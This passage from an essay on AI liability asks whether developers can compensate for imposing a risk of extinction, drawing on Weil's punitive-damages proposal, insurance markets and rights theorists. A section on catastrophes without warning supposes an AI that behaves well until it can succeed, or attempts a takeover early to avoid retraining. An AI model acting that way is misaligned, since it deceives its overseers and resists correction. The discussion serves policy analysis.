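Neither scheme aims to compensate the shopkeeper. Weil says punitive damages are meant to deter, and he regards compensation as a happy byproduct when private companies pay damages. He also suggests in the AXRP interview that perhaps not all of the award should go to the plaintiff. Hanson would send much of it to a "more diffuse recipient" than the victims. Any money the shopkeeper got from such a recipient would be a success-dependent benefit, since a court can award it only after a near miss that she has survived. The developer pays the insurance premium before taking the risk, but the premium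 goes to the insurer, unlike the payments in Soares's "apocalypse insurance".

Weil's view of nuclear liability law also shows that he cares mainly about deterrence. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what American nuclear operators can owe after an accident and requires them to insure up to that limit, while the public bears the rest. This can get money to victims, but Weil rejects it as a model for AI because developers would have no financial reason to prevent harm above the limit.

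### Catastrophes without a warning

Both schemes depend on near misses, but a system clever enough to kill everyone might behave perfectly until it could succeed. Courts would then have no case to hear before the catastrophe.

Weil accepts that this is the main limit on his proposal. He thinks near misses are still likely, because a system may be short-sighted, or may care so much about finishing one task that it doesn't mind getting caught afterwards. A more ambitious system might try to take control too early, perhaps because it expects to be retrained, and harm some people before its developers shut it down. He adds that developers don't need to see even one such case, as long as they expect that a near miss would probably come before a catastrophe and that they would have to pay for the near miss.

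A developer that expects no near misses has no such reason to be careful, and neither does its insurer, which would pay no claims if everyone died. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) says that the scheme would not work for risks of this kind. He also thinks it would do little to restrain governments that took over AI development, or developers abroad with no assets that an American court could seize.

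### Preventing only the small accidents

A developer might also respond by preventing near misses without making extinction less likely. For example, it could bar its system from running drug trials but leave the system just as willing to deceive people.

Weil addresses this with the last fraction in his formula. It uses elasticity, which measures how much the catastrophic risk falls when the developer takes precautions against a particular kind of accident. If halving the accidents also halves the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. Courts would award more for accidents with a high elasticity, so the developer would save the most money by fixing faults that could cause both accidents and a catastrophe.

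The rest of the formula keeps a developer from lowering its expected payment by reducing only the chance of a near miss. If the developer cuts that chance from 1% to 0.5% and leaves the extinction risk alone, the award doubles to $1.6 trillion and the expected payment stays at $8 billion. Weil admits that this protection fails if the developer eliminates near misses. It also fails if the developer can't pay the award. With only $100 billion available, halving the chance of a near miss halves the expected payment from $1 billion to $500 million, although the extinction risk hasn't changed.

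### Can a jury price something that never happened?

Jurors would have to decide how likely a catastrophe was when the developer deployed the system, which Weil calls a formidable challenge. He suggests that experts list the ways the system might have caused a catastrophe, then test whether it was capable of each one and how likely it was to try. Adding up the expected harms would give a minimum figure, because the experts would probably miss some possibilities.

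Weil also argues that any policy on AI risk needs an estimate of the risk, at least implicitly, and that regulators have to make theirs earlier than juries do, when they know less. A jury must judge the risk by what the developer knew or should have known at the time, but it has seen the system fail, and the failure can help show what that was. Nor does Weil need juries to be accurate, because if they are as likely to set the award too high as too low, developers will expect to pay about the right amount.

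That last reply works only for awards that developers can afford. Say one jury sets the $800 billion award ten times too low and another sets it ten times too high. The first developer pays $80 billion, but the second goes bankrupt long before it pays $8 trillion. The mistakes don't cancel out, because courts can collect only the low awards in full.

Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of lawsuits can discourage the research society most needs, because a developer that studies its system's dangers creates evidence that plaintiffs can use against it. Weil's test partly addresses this by counting what the developer should have known, but it is hard to prove what an experiment would have found if nobody ran it. Ramakrishnan suggests making developers pay extra damages if they don't hire independent investigators. He still concludes that governments must require developers to investigate and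 reduce these risks beforehand.

### The law in late 2026

American law would have to change substantially before a court could make Weil's award. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed ordinary damages. The drug-trial award is 200 times the ordinary damages, and the $800 billion award would be 80,000 times the ordinary damages. Weil thinks judges are unlikely to change the law this much themselves. Legislatures could, but he concedes that they almost never make it easier to sue.

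For now, AI developers mostly face ordinary tort claims. Families have sued OpenAI and Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot service, over suicides that they blame on chatbots. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws specifically about the most powerful models, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says they focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Incident reports could help a court recognise a near miss, but they don't determine how much a developer should pay for it.

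In October 2026, US Representative Lori Trahan released a draft "CLAIM Act" that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes talks about letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Senate draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The override could matter a great deal to Weil's proposal, because tort law is mainly state law. He wants any federal statute to state expressly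 that it preserves tort claims.

### Insurers are withdrawing

Weil's scheme also needs insurers willing to cover AI, and many are now excluding it from their ordinary policies. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard clause that removes cover for injuries and property damage arising from generative AI. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports that Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had all filed by April to use this clause or their own version. By midyear, a review of state filings had found 2,369 exclusion records in 49 states. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported the same count in August, when no state-licensed insurer offered a product to replace the lost cover.

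*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the exclusions have continued to spread, including to professional liability policies. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

These clauses mostly concern businesses that use AI, such as a contractor or the company running the drug trial, so a leading developer might still find an insurer at a high enough price. But insurers that won't cover a $100,000 injury under a standard policy are unlikely to offer $800 billion of cover for a near miss. If a state adopted Weil's insurance requirement now, developers might have to use their own capital instead, and those without enough would have to keep their systems switched off.

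## Does it follow that no one may impose a risk of extinction?

If a developer has to keep its system switched off because it can't cover the possible damage, the system is banned in practice, even without a law against it. Nozick saw the same effect in a rule that lets people injure others if they fully compensate them. Acts causing injuries that nobody could pay for would be permitted on condition of payment, but "in effect they would be unallowed". He called the issue difficult and didn't pursue it.

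Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, calls Nozick's rule "cross and compensate". He adds that a ban of this sort is no exception to the rule, because the rule itself implies that people must not do what they can't compensate for. If extinction can't be compensated, the same reasoning would forbid causing it.

1. People may harm others without their consent only if they fully compensate them.
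2. Nobody can fully compensate anyone for extinction.
3. Therefore nobody may cause extinction without everyone's consent.
4. If nobody may cause a harm, nobody may risk causing it.
5. Therefore nobody may impose a risk of extinction without everyone's consent.

Hardly anyone would dispute step 3 or need a theory of compensation to accept it. Step 4 is the controversial one, and Nozick's remark doesn't support it, because he was writing about injuries that actually happen.

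### Driving and flying

A bus driver may not kill a pedestrian, and no payment could make up for it if she did. But she may drive through town, even though every trip carries a small risk of killing someone. If step 4 were true, driving a bus or flying a plane would be wrong.

In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Barbara Fried (2015) raises this problem for philosophers who refuse to add up harms to different people. She finds that some of their principles work only in a few odd cases, and would "rule out all action" if extended to the everyday conduct that causes nearly all accidental harm.

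Even if step 4 forbade only risks above a certain size, it could still forbid an ordinary drive. Nozick considered limiting each risk's expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. In the natural-rights tradition, stealing a penny violates someone's rights, so the limit would have to be about a penny. If a life is worth $10 million, a one in a billion chance of death has an expected harm of one penny. A Sunday drive with a one in a million chance of killing somebody who lives beside the road has an expected harm of $10, a thousand times the limit.

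Sobel makes a similar point with a pollutant whose only effect is to make people itch once a year. If the size of a harm made no difference to how wrong it is to cause it, releasing the pollutant would be as hard to justify as taking someone's spare kidney, and much of the world's industry and transport would have to stop.

People may also forbid some harms that can be compensated. Nozick imagines a stranger who says that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does. Even if $2,000 would fully make up for a broken arm, you would spend the month afraid. A system that allowed assaults as long as the victims were compensated would also frighten many people who were never attacked, and nobody would compensate them for their fear. Nozick thinks this gives the public a legitimate interest in banning such acts.

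### A right against risk

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, explains why driving is permissible while still holding that people have rights against risk. On his view, our right that others not impose risks on us is, like other rights, not absolute. Suppose you are on holiday and I suddenly need a little of a drug you own to save my life. I may take it, but I then owe you compensation. I may not take it for a small pleasure, or if you need it to save your own life.

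Following the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, McCarthy infers that infringing a right is permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds the right. For a risk, the burden is the harm discounted by its probability. An ordinary drive imposes such a small burden that convenience or pleasure can justify it. Speeding needs a better reason, such as getting a badly injured person to hospital. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation without their consent imposes such a great burden that, in normal circumstances, no amount of good could justify it.

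Intentions may matter too. Many people would object if McCarthy swapped his Sunday drive for an equally enjoyable game of Russian roulette, played on his neighbour with one bullet in a million chambers. The risk is identical, but the danger is part of the point of the game and only a side effect of the drive. An AI developer is like the driver in this respect, since it doesn't want anyone to die.

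Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, objects to weighing rights against goods and probabilities at all. He sees a difference in kind between an armed robber trying to enter a house, who has begun an aggressive act, and known robbers meeting for pizza, which only makes a robbery more likely. But Warren concedes that his approach would not obviously explain why the law may forbid drunk driving or dangerous science experiments. Launching an AI system that might kill everyone is more like a dangerous experiment than like either of Warren's cases, so McCarthy's theory is more useful here.

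Even a payment that left people no worse off could fail to respect them. In *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, Railton (1985) criticises Lockean theories of natural rights, including Nozick's. He complains that under Nozick's approach "compensation is nothing but a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends" (quoted in Hayenhjelm). If an AI company sends the shopkeeper $10,000 and launches its system the next day, it has treated the danger to her life as a business expense and overridden her entitlement to decide whether to accept it.

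McCarthy's theory is less open to this complaint than Nozick's. I may take your drug because my life is at stake, and I then owe you for it. Being rich enough to pay for the drug would not give me permission.

### Do the excuses for driving cover AI?

People defend ordinary risks on the grounds that everyone imposes them, they are small, everyone benefits, people have consented, or the public has approved them through its laws. Whether these defences also cover AI depends on the size of the risk. The table assumes a population of eight billion and independent risks.

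| Extinction risk of one project | Average number of deaths | Total risk if 10 developers each take it | Total risk if 100 developers each take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 80 million | 9.6% | 63% |
| 10% | 800 million | 65% | 99.997% |

Charles Fried's pool of mutual risks depends on everyone imposing risks on each other, but the shopkeeper has no dangerous project of her own, so she would gain nothing from adding the risk of extinction to it. Giving everyone the right to risk extinction would also be dangerous, because a single fatal AI launch would kill everyone in the pool, whereas a fatal car crash leaves nearly all other drivers free to carry on. If a million people each took an independent one in a million risk of extinction, humanity would have a 63% chance of dying out. Only a few developers could use such a right, so everyone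 else would be granting them a privilege and getting nothing in return.

A better defence is that the risk is small, but this works only for the one in a million risk of extinction in the top row of the table. That risk endangers the shopkeeper no more than a single Sunday drive endangers the driver's neighbour. A 1% risk is ten thousand times larger, and a 10% risk is a hundred thousand times larger.

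A developer would also need good evidence for a figure as low as one in a million. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that it has misunderstood its own system, and that in this case the real risk is 1%. That possibility alone adds

0.001 × 0.01 = 1 in 100,000,

which is ten times the risk the developer is claiming. Road safety officials can count last year's accidents, but nobody can count past extinctions.

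Shared benefits could justify more risk. About 170,000 people die every day, so the average of 8,000 deaths in the top row is about the number who die worldwide in 68 minutes. If AI could eventually prevent all deaths, a project that brought this forward by two hours would, on average, prevent more deaths than it caused. By the same arithmetic, a project with a 1% risk would need to bring it forward by about 15 months, and one with a 10% risk by about 13 years.

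Such averages can make even a 10% risk look attractive, but McCarthy would also ask how much each person has to bear. He gives no figure for the risk above which no benefit is enough, but giving someone a dose of radiation with a 10% chance of killing them, without their consent, surely exceeds it. A 10% risk is also close to the shopkeeper's risk ceiling. Most pedestrians who die on the road have already benefited from ambulances and delivery vans for years, while someone killed at an AI system's launch would have had no benefit from it.

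People under a flight path, unlike the passengers, usually haven't consented to the flight. McCarthy thinks even someone with a good enough reason to infringe a right should ask first, unless asking would be too onerous. For example, I needn't track you down on holiday before taking the drug. Asking eight billion people would be far too onerous for a one in a million risk, but the same effort seems modest when the risk is 10%.

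A developer can't presume that people would agree to the risk. Warren accepts presumed consent for a passenger who passes out on a plane and needs help from the doctor in the next seat, because the passenger would almost certainly want it. That reasoning doesn't apply to the members of PauseAI, who can say what they want and are refusing.

Laws are the usual substitute for individual consent. Nozick observed that trains can endanger a passer-by as much as being forced to play Russian roulette with a gun that has enough empty chambers. People allow trains and forbid the game because trains are valuable, and some institution has to judge whether an activity is valuable enough to allow. A legislature can set a speed limit that binds even those who voted against it. It could perhaps approve a one in a million risk of extinction in the same way, if the benefits were large.

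But a legislature acts for its own citizens. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so an American licence would leave the other 96% without a vote. If the risk of extinction were 1%, approval would have to come from nearly the whole world. If it were 10%, even a global majority seems to lack the authority, because it would be forcing that risk on the minority. The exception would be a world already in comparable danger, where the project would reduce the overall risk.

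### Eight billion separate killings

Suppose that over several centuries murderers kill eight billion people one at a time, while the rest of humanity carries on. Each victim loses as many years as someone killed in an extinction would, and no payment could compensate either of them for those years. If we count only the loss of the victims' own lives, extinction is eight billion such harms at once.

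Extinction is far worse than the separate murders because it adds several losses. It defeats more of each victim's wishes, since nobody is left to carry on her work or bring up her children. On the total theory, the vast number of good lives it prevents also counts as a loss. But some of these losses differ only in degree from those of a murder, which can also frustrate the victim's wishes and prevent her from having children.

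On McCarthy's approach, endangering eight billion people is a much larger version of a familiar wrong. He imagines that Smith has a noxious chemical and doesn't want to pay for safe disposal. If Smith dumps it in a pond, one neighbour faces a one in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each face a one in a million risk. McCarthy thinks that if dumping it in the pond is wrong, so is pouring it into the river, because the rights of the million somehow combine, though he admits that how they do so is unclear. Still, pouring it into the river would kill one person on average, and so would imposing a one in eight billion risk of extinction. If saving a disposal fee can't justify the first, it can't justify the second either. Contractualists who consider objections one at a time have no such way to give a risk more weight when it falls on more people.

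Hayenhjelm (2018), in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, explores a principle that forbids imposing a risk of irreparable harm that would permanently destroy a whole kind of thing. Under this principle, risking extinction would differ in kind from driving. A fatal car crash leaves humankind in existence, so the principle could permit driving and forbid risking extinction.

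Losing a kind isn't always bad. Few people would mourn the smallpox virus if the last laboratory samples were destroyed. The principle therefore needs an account of why humankind is worth keeping, such as Frick's view that humanity has final value. The principle also needs a probability threshold, or it would forbid a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction even if taking that risk would save millions of lives.

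A more practical difference is that nobody could learn from an extinction. After a plane crash, investigators find the fault and engineers correct it, which makes later flights safer and is part of the reason we tolerate flying. Whatever the level of risk, the inability to learn from an extinction is a reason to demand stronger evidence of safety before an AI launch than before a new aircraft's first flight.

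### Could anyone receive an apology?

Hayenhjelm thinks an apologetic payment can right a wrong even when the harm is beyond repair. If so, perhaps a developer could right the wrong of extinction even though it couldn't make up for the deaths.

Hayenhjelm adopts a list of what an apology has to convey: that the event happened, that it was inappropriate, that the wrongdoer was responsible, that he feels remorse, and that he intends not to do it again. In one of her examples, a child who breaks an antique gramophone offers the owner her whole seashell collection, which expresses regret though it doesn't cover the damage. She contrasts this with the Bullingdon Club, a student dining club that reportedly paid generously for the restaurants it wrecked after its annual dinners but went on wrecking them.

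Like the club, a company that pays the shopkeeper before a dangerous launch can't sincerely regret what it is about to do. Hayenhjelm concludes that compensation offered before the harm can only be non-apologetic. Such compensation may tempt people to accept a risk, but it can't by itself justify imposing one.

After extinction, there would be nobody to apologise to. Hayenhjelm thinks that a wrongful act expresses contempt for the victim's rights, and that an apology has to correct this for the victim, for other people and for the wrongdoer. Extinction would remove all three, so the wrong would never be corrected.

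If the company takes the risk and everyone survives, an apology is possible. Hayenhjelm treats exposing people to a risk and harming them as two different wrongs, and the shopkeeper is still alive to hear an apology for the exposure. But an apology includes an intention not to repeat the act, so a company already preparing a more powerful and equally dangerous system could hardly offer one.

### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

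A developer's best reply is that stopping would make things worse. Suppose its rivals will create a 10% risk of extinction whatever it does. By joining the race and spreading safer methods, the developer could cut the total risk to 8%, including 3 percentage points from its own system. The shopkeeper's prospects would then be better than if the developer had done nothing. If Nozick's test applies to prospects, the developer owes her nothing for the risk.

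This reply is serious because, if the numbers are right, telling the company to stop would raise everyone's risk of death in order to keep the company free of blame. But using the reply to settle what the company owes has two difficulties.

If the company's own system kills her, she may be much worse off than if it had stayed out, because its rivals would probably have spared her, and having faced a lower risk beforehand does not make up for her death. The other difficulty is that every developer can make the same reply. Suppose there are three companies, and any two would be enough to keep the risk at 10%. Each can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would change nothing, but together they impose the whole risk, which would disappear if all three stopped. A company that makes this reply therefore has a reason to seek an agreement that binds the others. If it campaigned against one, it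 could no longer say that its rivals had left it no choice.

A developer can also argue that if it never builds the system, people will die of diseases the system might have cured. McCarthy's theory gives these losses weight, and preventing them could justify a small risk. That is a weaker justification for taking a large risk now if a few years of safety research would make the same cures available at a much lower risk.

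Neither version of the reply shows that anyone has received compensation. I had an excellent reason to take your drug, and I still owed you compensation for it. A developer that was right to take the risk would likewise owe its victims compensation if the catastrophe happened, and it would still be unable to pay.

### What a developer still has to do

A developer that can't repair a harm afterwards must do more beforehand, reducing the risk as far as it reasonably can, even at considerable cost. Hayenhjelm observes that a policy which leaves a risk higher than necessary to save money on safety wrongs everyone exposed, not only the people it injures. Smith's choice was easy to condemn because dumping his chemical was much cheaper than disposing of it safely. A developer that skips a month of tests to launch before a rival is making a similar choice, but exposes eight billion people to the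 risk.

Sunstein (2018) argues in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* that when a loss would be irreversible, it often makes sense to accept some losses to keep things as they are while gathering more information. Delaying AI would mean, among other losses, deaths that earlier medicine could have prevented, so the delay would be justified only while researchers were learning enough to lower the risk.

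The developer also needs someone else's permission. It has a strong motive to exaggerate when it claims that the risk is one in a million or that its rivals are more dangerous, so an independent authority would have to check these claims before the launch and be able to refuse. For any substantial risk of extinction, that authority would have to answer to people in many countries, and no such body exists. Until one does, a developer could at least publish its estimates, submit to outside tests and support the creation of an authority that could stop it.

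Penalties for launching without permission would have to apply immediately. McCarthy defends punishing a failed crime mildly and a successful one severely, because this keeps the expected punishment equal for equally serious attempts. This scheme works for attempted murder because the police can still arrest a successful murderer. Nobody could punish a developer after extinction, so the whole penalty would have to be for taking the risk, even if no one was hurt.

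The developer might demand compensation for being stopped. Nozick thinks society sometimes owes this to people whose risky activities it forbids, such as an epileptic who has to pay for taxis because he may not drive, even though he might never have hurt anyone by driving. But he denies that a factory's neighbours must compensate its owner for the profits he loses when they stop him from using a dangerous process. The shopkeeper would likewise owe the AI company nothing if the authority refused permission.
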